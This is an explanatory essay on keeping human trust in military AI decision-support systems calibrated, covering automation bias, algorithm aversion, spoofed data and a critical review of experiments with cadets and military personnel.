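# Keeping human trust in military AI calibrated when decisions are fast and data may be false

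## What calibrated trust in a military AI system means

Armed forces use AI software to combine intelligence from many sources, identify what their sensors have picked up, and recommend targets or plans. Normally a person is supposed to agree before anything happens, but that agreement is useful only if the person can tell when to believe the software. The goal is what researchers call calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. The idea predates present-day AI and comes from research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers, whose operators sometimes believed the machine when it was failing and sometimes refused to use it when it worked well.

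Suppose an operator sits at an air-defence console. A new contact appears 80 kilometres out, heading for a friendly base at 900 kilometres an hour. The display labels it a hostile strike aircraft, and the operator has one minute to press accept or reject. In that minute the aircraft will come 15 kilometres closer. Bombs may fall on the base if the operator rejects a correct label, and the battery may shoot down an airliner if the operator accepts a wrong one.

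The software behind that label is a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends an identification, target or plan that a person may accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists military uses for such systems, including telling friendly forces from enemy ones, routing units, allocating supplies and drawing up courses of action. It notes that most of these systems are still in development, though Ukraine, Israel and the United States have all used some in war.

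In the invented case, the inputs might be a radar track, a reply from the aircraft's transponder (the radio that reports its identity), an airline timetable and last night's intelligence report on enemy airfields. Real systems take in far more. One expert, as reported by Al-Monitor (2026), describes the US military's Maven Smart System as an overlay that fuses sensor data, satellite imagery, intelligence on enemy troops and deployment information. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, US Central Command's 2024 version drew on 179 data sources, and people in the industry say the number has since become much higher.

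The system's output can be as small as a label on a vehicle in a drone video, which an analyst can confirm or correct, or as large as a set of options for a commander. Different people may therefore give several approvals in sequence. A commander who picks one of the options is also relying on the label, whether or not they have seen the video. The last approval can also trigger further steps by the system. Rozouvan, after conversations with the company behind Maven's software, reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of the software can run automatically until a person approves a target, after which the system links the sensor to the weapon.

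US rules on autonomous weapons don't settle how much checking is needed for that approval. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets to people.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance, and anyone judging whether human oversight works needs that distinction. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose definition later researchers still use, describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which for a decision-support system means following the recommendation. An operator who presses "accept" is therefore relying on the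 system, though in everyday speech people would say the operator trusts it.

Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs inform the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. For example, an air-defence operator may believe that the system mislabelled two airliners last month, distrust it as a result, and intend to check the timetable before accepting anything. Then a second contact appears, forty seconds go by, and the operator presses "accept". The log records the operator's reliance but not their distrust.

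Operators may also trust automation without relying on it. Lee and See mention some who mean to use it but don't have time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. There is some military evidence that trust and reliance can differ. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found that the trust 17 US Army aviators reported did not predict how much they used simple automation in a simulator, but a heavier workload made them more likely to comply with its prompts.

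Scepticism expressed in a questionnaire is weak evidence that a crew will reject a bad recommendation, and a high acceptance rate is equally weak evidence that the crew trusts the system.

Trust in a military AI system is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. In *Trust in AI*, a study of military command for the British defence institute RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) warn that trusting too little can be as risky as trusting too much.

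Lee and See also ask how finely an operator's trust distinguishes good performance from bad. Trust has low resolution, in their terms, if the operator's confidence barely changes when the system goes from excellent to poor. It has low functional specificity if the operator has one general opinion of the whole system, even though the system recognises large airliners well and small drones badly. In either case, the operator could judge sensibly how good the system is overall, but that judgment would be little help in deciding whether to trust what it reports about a particular contact on the screen.

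### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Overtrust tends to show up as automation bias, which takes two forms. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as accepting a display's label of an airliner as hostile. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system raised no alert, as when a hostile aircraft approaches unlabeled and nobody checks the raw radar picture. Omissions are easy to overlook in an audit because there was no recommendation to accept, so no button press was recorded.

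Algorithm aversion is the rejection of automated advice that should have been followed. For example, a display correctly labels a contact an airliner, but the operator is convinced that an attack is under way and overrides it. The policy debate focuses mostly on fear of automation bias, but aversion also occurs. In *AI for Military Support*, Schneier (2026) quotes a study's abstract, which reports strong aversion to algorithmic advice in military decisions, especially where the risk of collateral damage was high.

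Kahn and colleagues, who looked for both automation bias and aversion in cadets with 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft, argue that reducing one error need not increase the other. Someone who accepts everything can't also be averse, but someone free of automation bias need not be averse either. As an invented example, suppose the system issues 100 identifications, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong, and four operators handle them differently (the figures for random rejection are averages).

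| What the operator does | Wrong identifications accepted | Right identifications rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects 10 at random | 9 | 9 |
| Rejects 20 at random | 8 | 18 |
| Rejects 10, of which 8 are wrong | 2 | 2 |

A commander worried about the first operator might sternly warn them that the system makes mistakes. If the warning makes the operator more suspicious but no better at spotting errors, the result is the third row, where the operator accepts two fewer wrong identifications but throws away 18 good ones. Telling that operator afterwards to trust the system more leads back to the first row. The fourth operator does better on both counts only because they can tell wrong identifications from right ones, for example by using a second sensor or knowing where the system fails.

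The table also illustrates a recent criticism of the research. The second and fourth operators each accept 90 identifications from a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, so both look perfectly calibrated by acceptance rate, even though one of them is guessing. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way, often by counting how frequently people follow the AI. The typical experiment makes the system better or worse and records whether reliance changes. This doesn't measure trust as an attitude, and a count doesn't show whether people followed the right recommendations. Raees and Papangelis prefer a stricter definition of appropriate reliance, which requires a person to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act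 on the difference. They found only 22 studies that met their criteria, and 20 of those used novices, so they offer little support for conclusions about trained crews.

Benk and Sokol also object, more fundamentally, that we can say trust matches trustworthiness only if somebody knows which recommendations were correct, the standard of correctness stays fixed, and the goals and options are settled in advance. These conditions roughly hold for the aircraft on the screen, since it either is an airliner or isn't, and whoever designs a training exercise knows which. They hold much less well when a system recommends a plan of attack, because there is no known correct plan to compare it with. Even if software correctly identifies a building as a command post, striking it today may be unwise. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. On that reading, the concept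 is sound for identifications, but a commander should be wary of any claim that a staff's trust in machine-made plans is well calibrated.

### In the loop and on the loop

The operator with two buttons is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each action. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself unless the human stops it. If the minute runs out and the operator has done nothing, the battery holds fire with a human in the loop but fires with a human on the loop.

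Missile defence is the standard case for the second arrangement, since incoming missiles can arrive faster than a person can respond. Balis and O'Neill give the reasoning that, within a narrow and well-tested task, responding late may be more dangerous than an occasional accident. They also report critics' worry that a supervisor who doesn't know the circumstances, or how the system arrived at its output, has little control beyond stopping the machine.

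*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) concluded from case studies of cars, airliners and air-defence systems that having a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents or errors. Balis and O'Neill go further and call the idea that decision-support AI merely assists a "reassuring illusion". They ask how much more agency a human has in pressing a button than in letting the machine act, if an algorithm has found, filtered and interpreted all the data. The answer surely depends on what the person can do before pressing it. An operator with a minute and a second, independent source can change the outcome for good reasons, but one with five seconds and only the system's label can change it only by luck. In that case, requiring a button press differs from letting the machine act mainly in what happens if the operator does nothing.

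### Less time to check, more need to

Militaries buy these systems largely for speed. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. Once one side uses AI to decide faster, the other feels compelled to follow. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which aircraft have only minutes of fuel left, the AI highlights one building on a crowded screen, and that building suddenly seems like the only option.

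The possibility of false data makes checking an AI system's output more necessary, but also slower. *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations*, a legal analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, makes the general point that biased, incomplete or adversarial data can distort AI-supported decisions in unpredictable ways. In war, an enemy has good reason to supply adversarial data. The obvious way for an operator to check the system's label for an aircraft is to look at the transponder reply. But if the enemy may be spoofing, that is, sending false signals that the receiver accepts as real, the reply proves little. The operator then needs a check that doesn't depend on it, such as a radio call to the pilot, a second radar or a fighter sent up to look. Those checks take longer, and some can't be done within a minute.

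Calibrated trust also requires operators to keep adjusting how much they trust a system. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, written by Marusich, Files and colleagues for the US Army's research laboratory, defines calibrated trust as trust that aligns with the system's trustworthiness. In a contested setting, that trustworthiness can change within an hour. Suppose the identification software got 95 of 100 aircraft right in last month's trials, and this morning an enemy began transmitting false transponder replies. The software and its test score haven't changed, but the operator's trust, which was reasonable yesterday, is now too high. If the spoofing stops tomorrow, an operator who stays suspicious will start rejecting correct identifications.

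Trust in a military AI system needs to follow moment-to-moment changes in what the system can do, including changes caused by its surroundings rather than by a fault in the machine. Lee and See call this temporal specificity. A long record of good service doesn't provide it. Regular testing helps, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that military users share performance figures with analysts for continuous evaluation and keep records of flaws and mistakes. Such testing can catch a model that has grown worse over weeks, but it is unlikely to catch a false data feed that began ten minutes ago. To detect that, the operator needs some indication, on the screen or from another source, of whether the data are reliable.

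## How trust in an automated adviser is built, lost and regained

Operators form an opinion of a system before they use it, based on what other crews say, their training and how the last such system behaved. Once they start using it, its results raise or lower their trust. Those results could bring trust into line with the system's actual reliability, but only if operators learn which recommendations were right, and in war they often don't.

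### What people base their trust on

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance covers what the system does and how well it has done it so far. For the invented air-defence operator, that might mean the software's score in last month's trials. Process covers how the system works and whether that method suits the situation, so it would include the software's heavy reliance on transponder replies. Purpose covers why the designers built the system and whether the crew is using it for that. Here, the designers wanted to tell airliners from strike aircraft and did not consider small drones.

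A system's track record and knowledge of how it works can lead to different conclusions about whether to trust it. When an enemy starts sending false transponder replies, an operator who knows only the record has no reason to doubt the next label, while one who knows how the software works can see that the record no longer applies. Lee and See argue that people rely on trust most when a system is too complex to understand fully. Much modern AI is that complex, so many operators have little besides the record to go on.

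The researchers Hoff and Bashir reviewed about a decade of experiments and sorted trust by where it comes from. *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics* (Thompson, 2021), a master's thesis by a US Marine Corps captain, applies their scheme to military AI. Dispositional trust is what a person brings to any machine, and it varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the person's workload, perceived risk, mood and knowledge of the subject. Learned trust is specific to a particular system. It starts with the system's reputation and the person's experience of similar ones, then changes with how the system performs in use.

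This scheme helps a supervisor work out why reliance differs. If two operators on the same shift rely on the same software to very different degrees, disposition or expertise may explain it. If one operator accepts far more recommendations at four in the morning than at noon, the cause is more likely to be tiredness than anything they have learned about the software, and more information about its accuracy probably won't help much.

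Thompson also warns that a human-like manner or the culture of the unit can raise trust in a system without making it more reliable. Only the system's performance, its fit to the task and how much of its working the user can see bear directly on whether it deserves trust. The thesis is a conceptual argument with no experiment behind it, but it raises the useful question of whether a given confidence-building measure would work just as well on a bad system.

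### What officers trust before they use anything

Some of the best evidence on military attitudes toward AI before use comes from surveys by Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented products whose features vary at random so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects the rating. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine the Army adopting a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale. According to his article for West Point's Modern War Institute, nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, which produced more than 800 ratings.

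Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25. These are some of his estimates.

| Feature of the AI technology | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Highest precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy | Some human control | −0.09 |
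| Use for intelligence collection | Use for strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths changed trust by about one and a quarter steps on the original scale, while precision changed it by less than half a step. Neither where the technology operated (on the ground, in the air or in space) nor which other countries had it made a clear difference.

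Lushenko concludes that officers remain sceptical of AI and don't simply defer to it, but their average trust ratings show less scepticism than his conclusion implies. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral, average trust was 0.59 even for fully autonomous systems and 0.70 for the most precise ones, though it fell to 0.47 where civilian deaths were highest.

The survey also told officers how precise each system was and how many people it would kill. A real crew has to work that out, so the results show what officers would value if they knew it, but not whether they could tell a precise system from an imprecise one. Lushenko acknowledges that a survey can't reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of a crisis. He presents the findings as being about strategic decisions, although the scenario describes Army forces using a new technology in a war. He argues that the attitudes probably carry over between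 levels.

The people who will operate these systems may start with a different level of trust from senior officers. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets training to become officers. He reports in the Modern War Institute article that they trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission. Commanders could therefore be wrong to assume that junior staff share their caution.

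Officers may also support a technology they don't trust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, describes another survey at the two war colleges, in which each officer read about one kind of AI or a neutral baseline. Officers' trust in AI that made strategic decisions was 18.8 per cent below the baseline when machines oversaw it and 10.5 per cent below when humans did. Their support for AI that made tactical decisions under machine oversight was about 6.5 per cent above the baseline, and higher than their trust in it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept it.

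In that survey, officers who feared falling behind other countries tended to trust AI more. In the conjoint experiment, telling officers that China or Russia had the technology made no clear difference. The experiment is better evidence on this point because it varied the rival at random, whereas the surveyed officers who feared falling behind may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

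### Learning from results

Once people use a system, its results start to matter more than its reputation. A simple rule shows how this could work:

new trust = old trust + a × (outcome − old trust)

Trust runs from 0 to 1. The outcome is 1 if the recommendation proves right and 0 if wrong. The parameter a sets how much one result counts. Suppose a is 0.3 after a failure and 0.05 after a success, so failures count more. Both numbers are invented for illustration, not fitted to data.

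If an operator's trust is 0.9, one failure lowers it to 0.9 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9), or 0.63. The next success adds only 0.05 × 0.37, which brings trust to about 0.65. It takes 18 consecutive successes after the failure for trust to pass 0.85, and 26 in total for it to return to 0.9.

Under the rule, trust also settles in the long run at the level where the average gain from successes equals the average loss from failures. For a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, that level is 0.60 if the operator sees every result. It rises to 0.94 if the operator discovers only one failure in ten and takes the other nine for successes. If we read trust as the expected chance of a right answer, the same operator trusts the system too little when every failure comes to light and too much when only one in ten does.

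The Modern War Institute article describes trust as hard to gain and easy to lose, but Lushenko's surveys can't show this because they measured attitudes at one point in time. He does cite earlier research in which users' high initial trust in AI declined as the systems underperformed and made mistakes. That research supports the direction of the example, but not its numbers.

When an automated adviser is steadily accurate, people stop looking for errors. If software is wrong once in 100 recommendations and each check takes a minute, a crew spends 100 minutes checking for each error it finds, and 99 of those checks seem wasted. If the crew then checks less, it sees fewer errors and trusts the software more, although the software hasn't improved. Researchers call this lack of vigilance automation complacency.

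According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on medical AI, people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks to do at once and they are near the end of a shift. It also cites reports that people accept a machine's guidance most readily when it advises that a case is normal. The military equivalent would be a screen with no alerts. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

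Evidence is mixed on whether a lighter workload reduces over-reliance on automated advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants using prescribing software made errors of both omission and commission. Harder tasks and interruptions made no difference, contrary to what the researchers expected. When the software correctly flagged prescribing errors, participants made far fewer of them, so removing the software would also have done harm. The researchers add that attempts to reduce over-reliance, including encouraging people to verify the advice, had so far achieved little.

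People can make many more errors when a system that has seemed reliable gives them wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The drop was smaller among very experienced readers but still large, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Because every reader saw the correct run first, we can't tell from the study how much of the drop came from that run and how much from the wrong advice itself.

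### How war breaks the feedback

In the radiologist study, the researchers knew the right answers, but military operators may wait a long time to learn whether the system was right. For example, an unidentified aircraft turns back before anyone fires, and nobody ever confirms what it was. Or a strike destroys a building, and a different unit establishes days later what was inside but doesn't tell the analyst who accepted the system's label. In the updating example, trust then stays where it was, or may even rise if the operator mistakes the absence of bad news for success.

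When a deception succeeds, the operator sees no failure to learn from. Suppose false transponder replies lead the software to label 20 military aircraft as airliners, and the operator accepts every label without discovering the mistake. If each label counts as a success, the operator's trust rises from 0.90 to 0.96, even though all 20 were wrong.

Even when people know something went wrong, they may correct the wrong thing. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this using a naval battle game, with support from the US Office of Naval Research. Each player commanded five aircraft and had two AI advisers. DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft to send to protect the player's own carrier, and OffenseAI recommended how many to send against the enemy's carrier. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes,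 with 30 seconds for each, and saw their score at the end. Thirty video-game players took part, and the analysis covers six games from each of 26 of them.

The timing of the defence mattered most. Players scored best when they launched defensive aircraft late and a few at a time, whereas DefenseAI's usual strategy was to launch them immediately and in a batch. The timing of the attack mattered less. Yet after a bad game, many players who had attacked early kept the same defensive strategy and attacked later in the next game, against OffenseAI's usual advice. After a good game, they were more likely to keep attacking early. This dependence on the previous result was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

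Parakh and Feigh interpret the pattern as misplaced blame, but they infer the blame from what players did. They also suggest that players may have attributed their losses to a weak defence and held back attack aircraft as a reserve. Those players would have been right about the weak defence, but holding back aircraft was a poor way to fix it. Players rated their trust in each adviser after every game, but the published analysis omits those ratings. The "best" strategy here is the one that scored highest in these games, since nobody proved which strategy was optimal.

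The experiment offers some support for the idea that failures affect people more than successes do. Players shifted towards caution more after heavy losses than after big wins (p = 0.043), though there was no clear difference after milder results (p = 0.135). These findings are about tactics, and trust may change differently.

The design also shows why a result can be a poor guide to the quality of advice. Players had fully trained advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games, where scores tended to be higher. Anyone who judged the advisers by the score would have tended to prefer the poorly trained pair. War has the same problem, because the outcome depends on the enemy's strength as well as on the advice. The players also had better feedback than many commanders get, since they could watch a running score and their game ended within minutes.

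An enemy can exploit misplaced blame. Thompson imagines an attacker who wants to discredit software that identifies objects in satellite images, but who cannot corrupt it. The attacker lets the satellite photograph a decoy aircraft, hides the decoy, and then publicises the real aircraft's presence in another country. After several episodes like this, users begin to doubt the software, even though it works as well as before. They may search for a fault that isn't there, stop using the software while they search, or give the job back to people, who do it more slowly.

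Thompson notes that the attacker has to overcome the trust users regain whenever the software performs well. In the updating example, this needn't take much effort, because one exposed decoy after every 18 successes would keep trust moving between about 0.58 and 0.84 indefinitely.

The harm spreads further if users judge all the tools on their screen as one. After a decoy fools the image software, users have reason to be warier of other tools that use the same images, but not of a supply planner that doesn't use them. An operator who knows which data each tool depends on can limit their doubt to the tools that may be affected.

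### Repairing trust

Trust in an automated adviser should not be restored until the reason it fell is known. If the software still has the fault that caused the error, the crew is right to distrust it. If an enemy fed it false data, the software may be sound but the data feed still unsafe, so trust should return only for recommendations that don't depend on that feed. If the enemy staged a decoy to discredit the system, there may be nothing to fix, and users need a credible account of what happened.

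How trust recovers is less clear. In *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, Kraus et al. (2019) noted that researchers did not yet fully understand how trust builds up, how it changes during use and what drives the changes. They suggested that calibrated trust could be a benchmark for designing tutorials, user guides and other information people get beforehand. For a military crew, that information could include known weaknesses, because an expected failure is weaker evidence of problems elsewhere in the system.

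Trust could be slow to recover through ordinary use in a military unit. If the unit gets one confirmed result a week, the 18 successes in the updating example would take more than four months. Replaying recorded cases with known answers could provide as many in an afternoon. The cases would have to include some that the repaired system still gets wrong, because a run of easy successes would raise trust without people learning when to withhold it.

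Parakh and Feigh propose another aid, a display that shows how much each decision contributed to the result. It might have drawn their players' attention to the defence, but they didn't test it. It would also depend on somebody knowing the result, and on the enemy not having faked it.

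## Measuring whether users rely on the system too much or too little

Recorded cases with known answers can help a crew regain trust in a system, and can also show how often the crew follows bad advice and how often it rejects good advice. A two-by-two table separates these two errors.

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
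| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that users follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that they reject. Suppose a system issues 200 recommendations, 180 right and 20 wrong, and a crew follows 8 of the wrong ones and rejects 9 of the right ones. Its over-reliance rate is 8 out of 20, or 40 per cent, and its under-reliance rate is 9 out of 180, or 5 per cent. Dividing both numbers by 200 would give 4 per cent and 4.5 per cent, which would hide how much more often the crew errs when the system is wrong.

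The table leaves out what the user thought beforehand. An operator who has already decided that a contact is an airliner will accept the label "airliner" without relying on it. To detect reliance, evaluators have to record the user's answer before the advice appears and then check whether the user changes it.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues used this method in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more, which were partly obscured.

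After most answers, a teammate offered a recommendation, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The survey described the teammate as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 members of the public, aged 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

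Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the five easier cases, because in the five harder ones one feature was completely hidden and nobody could check the advice by eye.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong AI advice followed | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Right AI advice rejected | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Wrong advice followed, as a share of wrong-advice trials (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

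The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the trials counted, whether the advice was right or wrong, which makes over-reliance look rarer than it was. The last row uses only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. On that measure, cadets followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve, and the public nearly one in five. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent, don't overlap. Even these rates may understate over-reliance, because a user whose first answer was already wrong could not switch to a wrong answer.

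The aversion figures have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers advice that contradicted the user's first answer, but the totals look too large for that. The 702 members of the public did five easier trials each, or 3,510 in total, and about 45 per cent of all trials came with AI advice. That gives roughly 1,580 trials with advice, almost exactly the number in the table. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 519. If the advice was right half the time, at random, it would have contradicted the first answer in only about half of the trials with advice, however accurate the users were.

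The totals probably include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer may have counted as rejecting right advice. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, so this could account for much of the 44.4 per cent. This is an inference from the published totals, and the researchers may have counted in some other way. The experiment is decent evidence that cadets resist wrong advice, but it remains poor evidence that they reject good advice until the researchers publish separate figures for trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet.

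### When rejecting good advice is reasonable

Even a genuine rejection of right advice needn't be a mistake in judgment. Suppose a user is right 77 per cent of the time and the system 90 per cent, their errors are independent, and they disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. One of them must be right. The chance that it is the system is

(0.90 × 0.23) / (0.90 × 0.23 + 0.10 × 0.77) = 0.73

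and the user should normally switch. If the system is right only half the time, the same sum gives 0.23, and the user should ignore it. With independent errors and two possible answers, the rule is simply to side with whoever is more often right about cases like this one.

The cadets could not apply that rule, because nobody told them how often the AI was right. If right and wrong advice were equally common, as the design suggests, a cadet who ignored all of it did better than one who followed it. The public had less to lose by following the advice, since they scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance.

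The cadets did know how the survey described the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The matched public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Paying attention to test results is a good habit, but it didn't help here because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

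Cadets switched from their first answer in 6.5 per cent of trials with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with advice from a human analyst, a difference that could easily be chance. If people are as reluctant to follow a colleague as an AI, their reluctance isn't aversion to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the system from users' confidence in their first answers.

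The harm each error could do also matters. If the system recommends firing and has a 73 per cent chance of being right, there is a 27 per cent chance that it is wrong, and the target may be an airliner. An operator's refusal counts as aversion if the system turns out to be right, but few commanders would want to train operators not to refuse in that situation.

### What the cadets can and cannot show

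The cadets' lower rate of over-reliance fits Kahn and colleagues' suggestion that military education and exposure to AI help, but the researchers say they can't prove it. Cadets and the public differed in many other ways. The cadets came from a single American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and the surveys took place three years apart, a period in which AI chatbots became common. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey. They were also students who could earn a small course bonus, so the result may not hold for sergeants, mid-career officers or anyone who has been awake for 20 hours.

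The experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to notice something the AI missed. Participants could not revise their answer when the AI teammate gave no recommendation.

General questions about trust may not show how much people rely on AI. Cadets and the public had almost the same average score for trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The groups did differ when asked whether AI is more accurate than humans. Among the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points.

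The design and the comparison group both come from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). In Russia and China the samples covered only people in cities, while elsewhere they represented all adults. Reliance followed the curve Horowitz and Kahn expected. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most background.

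The survey can't show that a one-day introduction to AI is worse than none, because it compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course. Its measure of background also gave most weight to having used AI and heard about it, and only a fifth to knowing how it works. According to Kahn and colleagues, just 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the top of the curve is weak evidence about experts.

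### Strikes and shooting decisions

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the study whose abstract Schneier quotes, reports a different pair of experiments, in which participants judged strikes instead of aircraft. It was published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. The researchers replicated the interface and functions of a real targeting system and tested the replica on 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

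Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. Giving participants more detail removed this difference. A reader commenting on Schneier's post adds that participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data with each strike. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

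This is the best evidence so far that soldiers don't automatically defer to a targeting system, but it is a different kind of evidence from the West Point experiment. The gap shows how participants treated the AI compared with a human source, not how often they accepted wrong advice. They could have approved too many strikes from each source and still shown aversion to the AI. The aversion also may not have been a mistake. If the software is less reliable than an intelligence officer, people who approve fewer of its strikes are well calibrated.

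The same caution applies to the detail that closed the gap. The abstract describes more thoughtful evaluation of recommendations, which is encouraging. But a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the extra strikes approved are good ones, since a display that made every recommendation look well founded would also close the gap.

In the Australian experiments, participants could see the evidence. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked officer cadets to imagine controlling a remote gun that protected colleagues 500 metres away. Each cadet watched 12 short films in which a stranger approached and produced a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. Some films had an AI label that correctly identified what was on the screen, some had a wrong label, and the rest had no label.

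Labels made no significant difference in the first round, with 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the pictures were clear enough that nobody needed a label, so they darkened and blurred the films and ran a second round with 27 different cadets. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but labels still had no significant effect. In one breakdown of the blurred films, cadets did best with wrong labels (72.2 per cent correct), then with right labels (69.4) and worst with none (66.7). These differences are not good evidence that wrong labels help. The 27 cadets made only about 108 decisions for each kind of label, so a real difference of ten points could have gone undetected.

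Most of the cadets' mistakes involved an oddly shaped camera. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that, in the clear films with wrong labels, cadets made the right decision about a person in military clothing 94 per cent of the time if the person carried a rifle, but 32 per cent of the time if the person carried the camera. This means they shot about two-thirds of the people carrying the camera. In the blurred films, they shot about four-fifths.

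Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that cadets tended to hesitate before shooting. They report that in the clear films, cadets were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have fired. Those figures are inconsistent with the results for the camera. They do fit if cadets were right in 96.1 per cent of their decisions to hold fire and 68.9 per cent of their decisions to shoot. In that case the cadets shot too readily, and training them to hesitate less would make things worse. An evaluation of a real crew can easily go wrong in the same way, if it divides the number of correct decisions of each kind by how often users made that decision instead of how often they should have made it.

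### Field reports of over-reliance

Accounts from actual wars describe much more deference. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendations without corroborating them. Another reader of Schneier's post thought the Israeli finding was hard to reconcile with reports repeated in the paper itself. According to those reports, Lavender, an Israeli system, identified more than 37,000 targets early in the Gaza campaign, and many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

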